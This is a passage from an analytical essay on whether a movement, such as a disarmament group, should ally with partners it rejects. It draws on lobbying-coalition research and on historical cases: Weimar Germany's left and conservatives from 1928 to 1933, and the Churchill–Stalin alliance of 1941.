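The table also shows why a group should compare an alliance with parallel action as well as with doing nothing. If the two groups lobbied separately for the same law, they might give it a 30% chance of passing while raising the harmful law's chance by only half a percentage point. An alliance would then add 5 points to the good law's chance and another 1.5 to the harmful one's. To justify the alliance over parallel action, the catastrophe would have to be 30 times as bad as the harmful law, compared with 13 times when the alternative is doing nothing.

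### Do mixed coalitions win more often?

Most of the evidence on Δp comes from research on lobbying. The US Congress is convenient to study because thousands of bills compete for committees' attention and most get none. In *Prioritized Interests*, Lorenz (2017) examined 4,757 bills from the five Congresses between 2005 and 2014. He scored each bill by counting the different industries and causes represented by its supporters and subtracting the same count for its opponents. Three supporting organisations therefore add 3 to a bill's score if they come from three industries, but only 1 if they all come from the same industry.

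Bills with more diverse support were more likely to be considered in committee. Lorenz compared a bill one standard deviation below the average on his measure of diversity with a bill one standard deviation above it, a difference of about 18 industries or causes. With all other variables at their averages, the second bill's probability of consideration was 9.3% higher. He probably means percentage points, since his coefficient implies that the odds rise by about 80%. The same comparison for the net number of supporting organisations gave a 10.8% lower probability for the bill with the higher number. Campaign contributions made almost no difference.

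Lorenz's coefficients also give a rough estimate of the effect of one new ally when supporters already outnumber opponents. An organisation from an industry or cause that the supporters lacked raises the odds that a bill is considered by about 2%, while one more organisation of a kind they already had lowers them by about 1%. The bill's sponsor matters far more. Bills sponsored by a majority-party member of the committee had about 12 times the odds of those sponsored by a minority-party member from outside it. Lorenz concludes that even a very diverse coalition will not overcome this advantage, and that lobbying more likely helps to decide which of the majority's bills go forward.

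In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz explains why diverse coalitions do better. A committee chair has time for few bills and wants to avoid those that will fail later. Supporters from many industries and causes have ties to many legislators' districts, so their support is an early sign that a bill can survive. This sign is more useful when different parties control the two chambers or the presidency, and diverse coalitions did better in those years. Lorenz gives two Republican bills as examples. The attempt to repeal and replace the Affordable Care Act faced opponents more diverse than its supporters, and it failed. The tax cuts that passed in the same Congress had more opponents than supporters, but the opponents were less diverse. He chose both examples knowing their outcomes, so they illustrate his explanation but don't test it.

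In Europe, diversity helped lobbying coalitions only on some issues. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, analysed 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. When an issue was salient among lobbyists, coalitions that combined different interests, such as businesses and charities, had significantly more success than uniform ones. On issues with low salience, the more diverse coalitions did worse. Junk expected policymakers to worry more about a lack of broad support when many groups were competing over an issue. She also expected this competition to push unlike partners to solve their problems of cooperation. Without that pressure, the partners still have to put effort into working together and still risk their reputations.

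A movement may therefore lose by taking on an unlikely partner while few other groups are lobbying about the danger it warns of, but the same partner may be useful once many groups are. However, Junk measured salience among lobbyists, and the public can be familiar with an issue long before many organisations lobby on it.

### The one study that separates party from profession

Lorenz and Junk measured diversity by counting industries, causes and types of organisation, so a coalition of a steelmaker, a union and a wildlife charity counts as diverse even if all three get on well. Maraam Dwidar separated this organisational diversity from partisan diversity, which is closer to what divides a group from a partner whose views it rejects.

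*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) studied nearly 350 rules that US federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. An agency has to publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to them in the final version. Groups often sign comments jointly, which gives researchers a record of who worked with whom. Dwidar used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that a coalition's comment shared with the final rule, and measured the coalition's influence by the amount of shared language.

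In the Niskanen Center podcast *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), Dwidar said that a coalition of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Sony would be organisationally diverse, while one of the ACLU and the National Rifle Association would be bipartisan, since one leans Democratic and the other Republican. In her research, organisationally diverse coalitions had significantly more influence, with what she called "really striking effect sizes", but bipartisan coalitions had no such advantage. Dwidar thinks that different kinds of organisations bring different information to a proposal and gain credibility by agreeing on it, without the divisiveness of partisanship.

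Of the lobbying studies, this one provides the most direct evidence on mixed alliances, and it does not support the hope that agreement between political opponents impresses officials. It is weaker evidence that such agreement has no effect. About 77% of the coalitions had at least one kind of diversity, but most consisted of nonpartisan groups, alone or with groups that leaned towards one party. Coalitions that included both sides were apparently much less common, so a moderate effect could have been hard to detect. Civil servants may also respond differently from elected politicians, who have to think about both parties' voters.

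Shared wording is also an imperfect measure of influence. Comments may match the final rule only because they quote the draft rule and the final rule repeats it. Dwidar removed such quotations by hand from about 225 comments and found that the new scores correlated at about 92% with the old ones. This check does not rule out the possibility that experienced groups ask for what they expect the agency to accept.

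Her results on size and salience are hard to reconcile with the others. The published study found that larger and better-resourced coalitions had more influence, whereas Lorenz found that larger coalitions counted against a bill. The published study also found that coalitions had more influence when salience was low. This need not contradict Junk, because coalitions in general could do better on low-salience issues even if mixed ones lose their advantage there.

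Dwidar's second rulemaking study, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, found that for groups representing disadvantaged people, working in a coalition was not by itself associated with more influence on their behalf, but organisational diversity and financial capacity were. She draws a similar lesson in *Power to the Partners*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, from records of more than 20,000 organisations and 1,700 coalitions. In her account, successful coalitions combine different backgrounds and specialities and can learn and adapt. But all these organisations campaigned for social, racial or economic justice, so they had far more in common than a disarmament group has with a party it considers dangerous.

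Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) examines lobbying in the years before the American welfare reform of 1996. Phinney argues that advocates for poor people made up for their lack of money by working with very different partners. The partners contributed different resources, and their cooperation conveyed information to legislators. A study of one reform is better at showing how an alliance gets legislators to listen than what the same advocates would have achieved without their partners.

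### Why success proves little

Groups don't form alliances at random. Phinney found that diverse coalitions are more likely to form when an issue is salient, when a bill's effects are uncertain, and when the two sides are so evenly matched that one more member could tip the balance. Lorenz points out that these conditions may also affect whether a bill advances.

Comparing the win rates of campaigns with and without mixed alliances can be misleading. Suppose 50 campaigns are on prominent issues and win 40% of the time, while 50 are on obscure issues and win 10% of the time. If every prominent campaign has a mixed alliance, no obscure one does, and the alliances have no effect, the campaigns with mixed alliances will still win four times as often. A researcher who compared the two groups would credit the alliances with a difference that came entirely from the issues.

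The bias can also make alliances look less useful than they are, if weak groups ally because they are losing. *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants* (Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, 2025) reviewed 80 articles published between 1985 and 2023. Most of the studies that compared weaker and stronger groups found that weaker ones relied more on coalitions, although a significant minority found the opposite. Groups are also more likely to form coalitions when a third party brings them together, as the Future of Life Institute brought Sanders and Bannon to one conference. An organiser who can do that may well help a campaign in other ways.

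Allies may also join a bill's supporters because it is succeeding, rather than cause its success. More organisations lobby on a bill as it advances, so late support can look like the reason it advanced. Lorenz controlled for the number of organisations involved and argued that latecomers would bias his result only if they consistently came from new industries or causes and consistently favoured the bill. He had no good measure of uncertainty about a bill's effects, so he tried the bill's number as a rough substitute, reasoning that low numbers often mark proposals familiar from earlier Congresses. Including it did not change his result. Heaney and Leifeld, in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, suggest that groups may also contribute more to a bipartisan coalition if they take its bipartisanship as a sign that it will win.

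A bill that hurts nobody will attract diverse support and will also pass easily, so a correlation between diverse support and passage does not show that the support helped. In addition, the alliances that people expected to be disastrous mostly never formed. Those available for study are probably the more promising ones, so their record is a poor guide to what would happen if a movement worked with partners it has so far refused.

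Pritoni and his co-authors describe the findings on coalitions and influence as contradictory. Some of the disagreement may come from how studies define a coalition. In their sample, 59 articles counted groups as a coalition only if they coordinated their activities, 12 counted everyone on the same side of an issue, and 6 required a formal organisation. Lorenz uses the loosest of these definitions, being on the same side. The industries and causes behind one of his bills may never have been in contact, so his result supports parallel action at least as well as it supports an alliance. The groups Dwidar studied signed the same document, which is much closer to a joint letter between movements.

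### Respectability, imitation and contrast

The lobbying studies measure what coalitions gain. Evidence on how much an alliance might advance the partner's other aims (Δq in the example) comes mainly from research on the European radical right, and none of it is about single-issue alliances.

The political scientist Vicente Valentim has studied how support for radical-right parties becomes acceptable. Some people who agree with such a party hide it because they expect disapproval. Valentim compared official election results with the votes people reported in surveys, and found that voters were more willing to admit supporting a radical-right party once it had entered parliament. Part of his evidence comes from the many countries that require a minimum share of the vote for seats. Parties just above and just below the threshold have almost the same support, but only those above it get in, so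 comparing them largely avoids the problem of selection.

Entering parliament brings a party much more public money, speaking time and regular news coverage than signing a joint letter about missiles. Voters also decide whether a party enters parliament, whereas a campaign group chooses its allies. The mechanism could still operate on a smaller scale. If a respected disarmament group appears beside a nationalist party, people who privately share the party's views on immigration may feel freer to express them. Valentim's results don't give a value for Δq, but they show that public status can change what people are willing to say, even if it persuades no one. The nationalists take a similar risk, because their members may start to find the disarmers' other causes respectable.

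Werner Krause, Denis Cohen and Tarik Abou-Chadi asked whether mainstream parties in Western Europe win voters back from the radical right by moving towards its positions. They tracked how voters switched between parties and found no evidence that this reduces support for the radical right. If anything, it seemed to lead more voters to switch to the radical right. Parties may move towards a rival's positions because the rival is already growing, so selection is a problem here too.

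Accommodation differs from an alliance on a narrow objective, in which each side keeps its position on everything else. Political parties also compete for the same votes, while campaign groups usually don't. The finding is most relevant to an ally that starts echoing its partner on other subjects to keep the partnership comfortable. A disarmament group that adopted its partner's language about immigrants would give up something its supporters valued, and could not count on winning over the partner's supporters.

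Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether radicals help or harm the moderates in their own movement. In online experiments about animal rights and climate campaigns, they kept the description of a moderate faction the same and varied what the other faction did. Support for the moderates rose when the other faction used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Participants saw the moderates as more reasonable by contrast and identified with them more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

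The two factions in these experiments wanted broadly the same thing and differed in how far they would go, whereas a rejected group agrees with the movement on one measure and differs on other subjects. The experiments therefore do not show that an alarming partner makes a movement look good. The benefit also came from contrast, which depends on the public seeing two separate factions. An alliance makes the groups harder to tell apart, especially if news reports blur any distance the partners tried to keep, so the result fits parallel action better than joint appearances. Opinions in an online experiment are also several steps removed from a vote in a legislature, so they are weak evidence about Δp.

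### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some partners cause trouble through the measure they support rather than their other views. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in his article "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists support laws that close liquor shops on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support the same laws because they sell more when the shops are closed. A politician can give the Baptists' reasons in public and accept help from both groups.

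Agreement of this sort is a modus vivendi in White's sense, and it usually needs no alliance, since the two groups never have to meet. The bootleggers may prefer to stay out of sight, because their open support would make the law look less moral. A strange partnership like this can succeed politically partly because one side supplies a public justification and the other has a steady financial interest in getting the law passed and keeping it in force.

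The allies' interests diverge over the details of the rule. Baptists want less drinking and bootleggers want less competition, so a law that closed the shops and also sent more police after bootleggers would lose the bootleggers' support. The side with money at stake also tends to follow the drafting more closely, because small changes in wording can affect its income. American rules on sulphur from power stations are a well-known example. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted to keep their customers. The resulting rules pushed new power stations to install cleaning equipment even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the West, which removed much of the reason to buy that coal.

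A disarmament group could meet the same problem. Suppose it wants to ban a class of land-based missile, and a company that builds missiles for submarines supports the ban because it expects the orders to move to sea. Both sincerely want the ban, but the company will also want a definition that leaves its own products out. The company's support makes the ban more likely to pass, but if governments then build as many missiles as before, the ban may do little or nothing to reduce the risk of war. This is an extreme case of the last row of the table.

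Rejected groups are often not bootleggers. A nationalist party that fears nuclear war may have no financial interest in the wording of a ban and may want the strongest one available. The partner that makes the law ineffective may instead be a company whose politics nobody minds. A group that judges partners by how objectionable their other opinions are can therefore suspect the wrong one. The group can check by asking each partner which clauses it would refuse to accept, then working out what the law would still prevent without them.

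## Germany, 1928–1933: an alliance refused and an alliance made

Between 1928 and 1933, Adolf Hitler's Nazi Party grew from a fringe party into the largest in Germany. The Communist Party (KPD) and the Social Democratic Party (SPD) both feared Hitler but refused to work together against him. The conservatives around Franz von Papen and Alfred Hugenberg looked down on him and made him chancellor because they expected to control him. By the summer of 1933, both left-wing parties and Hugenberg's own party no longer legally existed.

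### Why the Communists and Social Democrats stayed apart

Many of the KPD's founders had left the SPD over the First World War, and the events of January 1919 turned the split into hatred. Revolutionaries rose in Berlin against the new SPD-led government, and the Social Democrat Gustav Noske sent in volunteer troops. Soldiers murdered Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht, who had founded the KPD about two weeks earlier. In May 1929, Communists defied a ban on marches in Berlin, and the police, under the Social Democrat Karl Zörgiebel, shot and killed demonstrators and bystanders. Communists regarded the killings in both years as murders by a party that claimed to represent workers. Social Democrats saw themselves as defending an elected government against people who had repeatedly tried to overthrow it by force.

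The Communist International (Comintern), through which Moscow directed Communist parties abroad, turned the hatred into doctrine. Stalin (1924) had already called social democracy "objectively the moderate wing of fascism" and said that the two were "twins". In 1928 the Comintern's Sixth Congress announced a new period of capitalist crisis in which revolution was near. Social Democrats then looked like the main obstacle because they persuaded workers to settle for reform, and Communists called them "social fascists". Anyone who believed this would have found an alliance with the SPD against fascism absurd.

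The KPD offered a "united front from below", in which SPD members would ignore their leaders and fight under Communist direction. The SPD's leaders could hardly accept a plan to take their members away, and they had also chosen another partner. They thought the Catholic chancellor Heinrich Brüning a lesser evil than Hitler, so they kept him in office by declining to vote him down, and they governed Prussia with his Centre Party. This was a kind of non-aggression pact with Brüning, even though his spending cuts hurt the SPD's own voters. A pact with the KPD, which wanted to bring down both Brüning and the Prussian government, would have put this arrangement at risk.

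The Communists also misjudged the danger. *Der „wiederentdeckte" Hauptgegner*, a study based on the Comintern's archives, describes a meeting in April 1931 at which the Comintern official Dmitry Manuilsky said that the main enemy in Germany was Brüning's government and above all the SPD, rather than Hitler. Communist leaders in Moscow and Berlin believed that a recent mutiny among the Nazi stormtroopers had brought Hitler's party close to collapse, but fifteen months after the meeting it won 37.4% of the vote. Anyone who expected the party to collapse would have seen little to gain from an alliance against it, whatever they thought about 1919.

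### The referendum of August 1931

About two-thirds of Germany's population lived in Prussia, where the SPD's Otto Braun led the government. In 1931 the Stahlhelm, a right-wing veterans' league, tried to bring him down by forcing a referendum on dissolving the Prussian parliament. The Nazis and Hugenberg's party supported it, and in July the KPD joined them.

Historians long thought that Moscow had forced the KPD into this, but *Der „wiederentdeckte" Hauptgegner* reconstructs a more complicated story from the archives. The party's district secretaries rejected the idea twice in the first half of 1931, partly because it would damage the party's standing with Social Democratic workers. After a large bank collapsed on 13 July, Heinz Neumann, a rival of the party chairman Ernst Thälmann, decided that the referendum could now succeed. Thälmann objected that taking part would make a united front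 impossible for a long time. Neumann and an ally then wrote to Moscow behind his back, as if the whole leadership agreed with them.

On 17 July the KPD's Politburo voted against taking part. The Comintern's leaders could not agree and consulted Stalin, and three days later the party's leaders in Berlin learned that he wanted the party to take part. Thälmann said that of course they must carry out such an order. On 22 July, the day the party's committees approved the change, a Communist newspaper in the Ruhr published a long article explaining why taking part would be a mistake.

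The Communists tried to keep their distance from the Nazis. They gave Braun's government 24 hours to lift its ban on their paramilitary league, knowing that it would refuse, and then campaigned for a "red referendum" of their own. In a circular, the party even presented this campaign as the "decisive application" of the united front from below, a claim that Trotsky (1931), the exiled Bolshevik leader, mocked that August. The Communists had no pact with the Nazis and were acting in parallel with them, but their opponents ignored the distinction, and in Austria Social Democrats greeted Communist factory workers with "Heil Hitler".

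The referendum needed about 13.2 million votes, half the electorate, to succeed. *August 1931*, from Weimarer Republik e.V.'s online chronology, puts support at 37.1% of the electorate, or roughly 9.8 million votes. The right-wing parties had won 9.5 million votes in Prussia the year before, so unless many of their supporters stayed at home, most KPD supporters did. The KPD had failed to bring down Braun and had given Social Democrats another reason to distrust any later offer it made.

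### Trotsky's terms

Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army and then lost the struggle for power to Stalin, wrote to German Communists from Turkey in December 1931. *For a Workers' United Front Against Fascism* (Trotsky, 1931) proposed that the KPD offer the SPD a strictly limited alliance. The parties would have no common platform, publications or banners, and would agree only on "how to strike, whom to strike, and when to strike".

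Trotsky wanted the agreement to cover practical matters, such as defending factories and workers' organisations, dealing with arsenals that the Nazis might seize, and coordinating the two parties' fighting groups in an emergency. Each party would remain free to criticise the other. The KPD would have to approach the SPD as an organisation, leaders included, because most Social Democratic workers would fight only alongside their own party. Trotsky denied that this meant treating the SPD as a lesser evil. He wrote that a person being poisoned in small daily doses by one enemy and threatened with a revolver by another should knock away the revolver first, without thinking any better of the poison.

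Trotsky's precedent came from Russia in August 1917, when General Kornilov marched on Petrograd against the government of Alexander Kerensky, which was holding Trotsky in prison. The Bolsheviks formed joint defence organisations with rival socialists. On his release, Trotsky went directly to a defence committee and planned the resistance with Kerensky's allies. Lenin insisted at the time that the Bolsheviks were fighting Kornilov but "do not support Kerensky".

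These terms are an early statement of what a narrow alliance requires, and they anticipate several of White's norms. The partners stay separate, criticise each other in public, and keep their protected commitments. Like Sunstein, Trotsky also preferred particular agreements to abstract ones. His example of a bad alliance was the Anglo-Russian Committee of the 1920s, in which Soviet and British trade-union leaders adopted a vague common platform that, he said, bound nobody to do anything. He thought electoral and parliamentary deals usually helped the SPD, while agreements to act together helped the revolutionaries. Within these limits, he was willing to deal with almost anyone. In a 1932 passage that the Trotskyist site WSWS reproduces, he named the devil, the devil's grandmother, Noske and Zörgiebel.

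The proposal was much less attractive to the SPD. Trotsky wrote openly that Communists should use the common front for a "flank attack" on the Social Democrats, and that the reckoning for Luxemburg and Liebknecht would come "at the proper time". He added that the Bolsheviks had settled their own score with the rival socialists two months after working with them against Kornilov. A Social Democrat could conclude that Communists would help save the SPD from Hitler and then try to destroy it. The terms protected each party's independence during the alliance but gave neither any assurance about what would follow.

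The SPD might still have taken the risk, because it was much stronger than the KPD in the factories. Trotsky (1932) put the Communist share of factory committees at under 4% and the Social Democratic share at 84%. But Trotsky had no authority over the KPD, and it never made the offer.

### What the two parties could have done together

The SPD and KPD together won more votes and seats than the Nazis in November 1932, at the last Reichstag election before Hitler took office. The first column below gives that result, and the second gives the result of March 1933, when Hitler was already chancellor. The figures come from the Bundestag's *Reichstagswahlergebnisse und Mandate in der Weimarer Republik*.

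| | November 1932 | March 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| SPD | 20.4%, 121 seats | 18.3%, 120 seats |
| KPD | 16.9%, 100 seats | 12.3%, 81 seats |
| SPD and KPD together | 37.3%, 221 seats | 30.6%, 201 seats |
| Nazis | 33.1%, 196 seats | 43.9%, 288 seats |
| Hugenberg's party (DNVP) | 8.7%, 52 seats | 8.0%, 52 seats |
| Centre and Bavarian People's Party | 15.0%, 90 seats | 14.0%, 92 seats |
| All seats | 584 | 647 |
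| Needed for a majority | 293 | 324 |
| Needed to block a two-thirds majority | 195 | 216 |

The two left-wing parties had 221 seats, 72 short of a majority, so they could not have governed alone. The two Catholic parties would have brought them to 311, but would then have had to govern with a party that wanted to abolish the republic. The left had enough seats to block any change to the constitution, which required a two-thirds majority. But both parties would have opposed a Nazi amendment anyway, so an alliance would have added little to that power.

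They could also help bring down a chancellor. In January 1933, both submitted motions of no confidence in Kurt von Schleicher, the general who had succeeded Papen. According to the chronology by Weimarer Republik e.V., he had no chance of surviving them. But a blocking coalition, one that agrees only on stopping something, has no candidate of its own, and Hitler succeeded Schleicher.

A majority would not have decided the outcome either, because parliament no longer chose the chancellor. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed chancellors himself and let them govern by emergency decree. The historian Mark Jones (2024) writes that Papen's 1932 government depended entirely on Hindenburg and had no electoral mandate.

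The left would therefore have had to stop Hitler mainly through strikes or armed resistance, and there are good reasons to doubt that it could have. It had a chance to resist in July 1932, when Papen removed Braun's government in Prussia by decree, and some members of both parties wanted to. Weimarer Republik e.V., citing the historian Eberhard Kolb, attributes the lack of a revolt to the division among workers and the army's determination to suppress any rising. An alliance could have ended the division but not the threat from the army. Strikes also gave workers little leverage when millions of people were looking for work. Trotsky had expected a civil war with the Nazis, and his plan for factory battalions was less useful against Hitler once he had been lawfully appointed and commanded the police.

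An open alliance might even have helped Hitler. Fear of communism drew many conservatives towards him, and they would have been more frightened if the SPD, the country's second-largest party, had joined forces with the KPD. It would probably also have lost the SPD the Centre's cooperation.

Some evidence points the other way. The Hawera Star's *New Cabinet of Germany* (1933), a New Zealand newspaper report based on a dispatch from Berlin, said that people expected a general strike if Papen became dictator, and that a general had warned Hindenburg of civil war. If Hindenburg took such warnings seriously, a united labour movement could have influenced him. But the warnings were about Papen, and they may have made Hitler, who had millions of voters, look like the safer choice.

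### The conservatives' alliance with Hitler

The historian Alan Bullock, quoted in The Bulwark, placed the "heaviest responsibility" for Hitler's rise on the traditional German right. Its cooperation with him began in 1929 with a narrow objective, when Hugenberg, a press magnate who led the German National People's Party (DNVP), recruited the Nazis for a referendum campaign against paying reparations for the First World War. The referendum failed, but the political scientist Daniel Ziblatt (2025) argues in *Warnungen aus Weimar* that the campaign made a fringe group respectable. In 1931, Hugenberg invited Hitler to a rally of the right in the spa town of Bad Harzburg, where Hitler's marching paramilitaries drew the most attention.

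Between 1928 and July 1932, the DNVP's share of the vote fell from 14.3% to 5.9%, while the Nazis' rose from 2.6% to 37.4%. The Depression explains much of this, and the figures don't measure how many votes Hugenberg's help brought the Nazis. But the DNVP's losses show that he failed to turn Hitler's popularity into support for his own party. The publicity from the first campaign could help the Nazis on other issues too, even though the campaign was limited to reparations.

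By January 1933, the conservatives wanted a government without the SPD or KPD but lacked the votes. Papen proposed to make Hitler chancellor and surround him with conservative ministers. According to the Hawera Star, Hitler at first refused because Papen also wanted to be commissioner for Prussia, a post that controlled two-thirds of the German police. Papen eventually took the title, but Hitler's lieutenant Hermann Göring took over the Prussian interior ministry and with it the police.

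The cabinet that took office on 30 January consisted of Hitler, two other Nazis and eight conservatives and nationalists, according to Gedenkort Papestraße's *Takeover of power by the National Socialists*. The other two Nazis were Göring and Wilhelm Frick, who ran the national interior ministry. Papen was vice-chancellor, Hugenberg ran economic policy, and non-Nazis held the army, foreign and finance ministries. *Hitler in Power*, a newspaper report from 1 February, called four of the conservatives "watchdogs" who would restrain Hitler. It added that even the Nazis admitted the cabinet was not a Hitlerite one, though they said a "harder fight has now begun". Each side evidently saw the other as an obstacle to overcome.

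Papen reportedly reassured a worried colleague by saying "We've engaged him for ourselves", and predicted that within two months they would push Hitler into a corner until he squealed. The political scientists Levitsky and Ziblatt (2018) quote the remark as a classic miscalculation. It comes second-hand from an account by the conservative Ewald von Kleist-Schmenzin, which a journal published in 1959, after his death. The exact words are therefore uncertain, but they fit the plan to outnumber Hitler in his own cabinet.

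### How capture followed by March

The conservatives held most of the ministries, but Hitler controlled the police. He wanted a new election, which Hugenberg was reluctant to accept because it could make his party dispensable. Weimarer Republik e.V. reports that Hitler overcame Hugenberg's last doubts by promising that the cabinet would stay the same whatever the result. Hitler could instead have sought a majority by bringing in the Centre. Its leader, the priest Ludwig Kaas, complained afterwards that Hitler "deliberately broke off negotiations", according to Time.

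- 1 February: Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag.
- 4 February: Hindenburg signed a decree that restricted demonstrations and political publications.
- 28 February: The day after a fire in the Reichstag building, the government curtailed freedom of the press and assembly and let the police hold suspects indefinitely without trial. Mass arrests followed.
- 5 March: The Nazis and the DNVP together won 340 of the 647 seats.
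- 23 March: The Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws by decree.

The Nazis still needed the DNVP's 52 seats for a majority after the election, so Hugenberg's party had some leverage in parliament. This leverage was of little use, because the party's leaders also wanted to suppress the Communists, the first targets of the new police powers. By the time those powers threatened the conservatives themselves, the conservatives could not revoke them.

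The Enabling Act needed a two-thirds majority, which the government did not have by itself. Kaas told the Centre's deputies that they had to preserve their soul but that refusing would have unpleasant consequences for the party. He also argued that the government would get its way by other means if the vote failed. All 73 Centre deputies present voted for the Act, which passed by 444 votes to 94.

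Ziblatt writes that the Centre could have blocked the Enabling Act, but that depended on other parties. If only the Centre's 73 deputies had changed sides, the Act would still have passed by 371 to 167, with 69% of the vote when it needed two-thirds. The Centre would have needed help, for example from its Bavarian sister party, whose 18 votes would have brought support down to just under 66%. The 81 Communists could not vote because they were in custody, in hiding or abroad, and 26 Social Democrats were also missing. If these 107 deputies had been present and opposed the Act, the Centre's refusal would have defeated it.

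The Centre dissolved within months. Hugenberg left the cabinet in June 1933, when the DNVP also dissolved, and Papen lost his post in August 1934. The day after Hitler's appointment, Hugenberg reportedly said that he had just committed the greatest stupidity of his life by allying himself with "the greatest demagogue in world history". The historian Gerhard Ritter published this remark in 1954, so it too may be inexact. If he did say it, Hugenberg stayed in the cabinet for nearly five months after recognising his mistake.

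### Pacts with authoritarians

In 1978 the political scientist Juan Linz found a similar pattern in other countries, attributing the end of many democracies to a party that had "greater affinity for extremists on its side of the political spectrum" than for moderate parties on the other side. Based on his work, Levitsky and Ziblatt advise party leaders to keep authoritarians off the ballot and out of their own ranks, refuse any alliance with them, and avoid joint appearances that make them respectable. If an authoritarian might win anyway, they recommend uniting with rivals who are, in Linz's words, "ideologically distant but committed to the survival of the democratic political order".

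Levitsky and Ziblatt give Belgium as a successful example. In 1936 two far-right parties won almost 20% of the vote. The Catholic Party could have allied with them, but it backed a government with the Socialists and Liberals instead. In Finland, conservatives first tried to use the violent, anti-communist Lapua Movement, and the prime minister even offered it two cabinet posts. As the movement's attacks spread from Communists to Social Democrats, most of the centre-right parties joined the Social Democrats in a "Lawfulness Front", and the former prime minister, by then president, banned Lapua. Finnish conservatives made a mistake much like Papen's, but they had not put a leader of the movement at the head of the government.

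In September 1930, the Nazis, the KPD and the DNVP held 225 of the Reichstag's 577 seats, so the remaining parties could still have formed a majority against them. By July 1932, the Nazis and Communists alone held 319 of 608 seats. After that, nobody could form a majority without the Nazis or the Communists, both of whom rejected the republic.

Linz's advice also gives little support to the alliance the SPD and KPD failed to make. Levitsky and Ziblatt treat politicians as authoritarian if they reject democratic rules, deny their opponents' legitimacy, tolerate violence or are willing to restrict opponents' liberties. The KPD wanted to overthrow the constitution, called its rivals fascists and had a paramilitary league. By this standard, the SPD was right to refuse an alliance with the KPD, even though a rising authoritarian party is White's clearest case for allying against a dominant adversary.

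Trotsky would have accepted almost any partner for a specific action, as long as both sides kept their freedom. Linz wanted partners who would still accept democratic competition once the danger had passed. His condition addresses the fear that Trotsky's terms left unanswered, but by the summer of 1932 it would have ruled out more than half of the Reichstag as partners.

### The Popular Front

The Comintern abandoned its policy too late to help anyone in Germany. In the spring of 1933, Communist publications were still blaming the SPD for the defeat. At its Seventh Congress, in Moscow in July and August 1935, the Comintern told Communist parties to form a Popular Front against fascism with social democrats and other non-communist groups. Popular Fronts won elections in Spain and France the following year.

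These alliances were broader than the one Trotsky had proposed, and he opposed them because the partners campaigned on common programmes and the Communists supported the resulting governments. The Communists had called social democrats fascists until recently and had changed course with Moscow's approval, so social democrats worried that Moscow could reverse the policy again, as it did after the Nazi–Soviet pact of 1939.

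## Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, 1941–1945

Germany broke the Nazi–Soviet pact after less than two years by invading the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. That evening Winston Churchill, the British prime minister and a lifelong anti-communist, promised to help Stalin fight. The United States entered the war in December. People who defend working with a group they reject cite this alliance more than any other, because the danger was obvious, Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths, and the allies won. They reason that if it was right to work with Stalin against Hitler, it can hardly be wrong to work with a party one merely dislikes.

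The alliance is much easier to judge now than it was then. Hoover (2010), in *On compromise and rotten compromise*, objects that the verdicts on examples from the Second World War are already settled, which hides how hard it is to tell at the time whether a deal will strengthen a cruel regime. The alliance also differs from one between campaign groups. Hitler had attacked both Britain and the Soviet Union, so the Soviets were going to fight him whether or not Britain approved. Churchill could have let the two countries fight Germany separately, so the case for the alliance depends on what cooperation added.

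### Churchill's decision

Churchill backed military intervention against the Bolsheviks in the Russian civil war and supported resistance to them well into the 1920s. But he saw Hitler as the more urgent danger years before Germany invaded the Soviet Union. In a broadcast to Americans (reproduced on Speakola) after the Munich agreement of 1938, he said that Britain, France and Russia should have jointly declared that spring that they would act if Germany attacked Czechoslovakia.

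Stalin's government instead signed a non-aggression pact with Hitler's on 23 August 1939, with a secret protocol that divided eastern Europe between them. The Red Army occupied eastern Poland in September, and within a year the Soviet Union had also attacked Finland and annexed the Baltic states. The Morning Star, a British left-wing newspaper, defends the pact by arguing that Britain and France had refused Stalin a united front, and that the pact let Hitler attack those two countries first. Churchill's complaint of 1938 gives some support to this argument, but the argument explains why Stalin wanted to stay out of the war better than it explains why he took his neighbours' land.

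Churchill made his remark about hell on 21 June 1941, the day before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, an attack the British government was expecting. His private secretary, John Colville, asked whether such an enemy of communism would not be betraying his principles by helping Russia. Churchill said that his only purpose was the destruction of Hitler, and that if Hitler invaded hell he would make "at least a favourable reference to the Devil in the House of Commons". He printed Colville's account in his war memoirs, and the 1951 Partisan Review essay *Winston Churchill* quotes it as an example of nineteenth-century cynicism.

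Churchill's broadcast the next evening was less cynical. *Churchill and the Two ‘Evil Empires’* (2002) quotes its promise of aid to "any man or state who fights on against Nazism". Churchill said of his long opposition to communism, "I will unsay no word that I have spoken about it". He explained the alliance by his own commitments and kept his freedom to criticise the Soviet Union, as White's norm of coherence requires.

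By then Stalin's regime had killed and tortured far more people than Hitler's. A review in The New York Review of Books quotes figures from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, including some six million deaths in the famine of 1932–33 and 700,000 in the Great Purge of 1937–38. By his count, the Gestapo had about 8,000 torturers before the war, when the Soviet secret police had 350,000. The reviewer thinks Churchill may not have known the details but fully understood what kind of tyranny he was helping.

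Stalin had his own reasons for distaste, since his new ally had tried to overthrow the Soviet government soon after it took power. *Winston Churchill* suggests that Stalin probably expected British and American conservatives to sympathise with Germany, and this may be partly why he received the offers of help so grudgingly.

### What the allies promised each other

Britain and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement providing for Joint Action in the War Against Germany* (UK Government, 1941) in Moscow on 12 July. Each promised to give the other "assistance and support of all kinds" and not to negotiate an armistice or peace without the other's consent. The agreement took effect at once, without ratification. According to Defense Media Network, the text was 96 words long, and a BBC announcer read it out the next day. Trotsky had earlier recommended a similarly limited pact to the German left.

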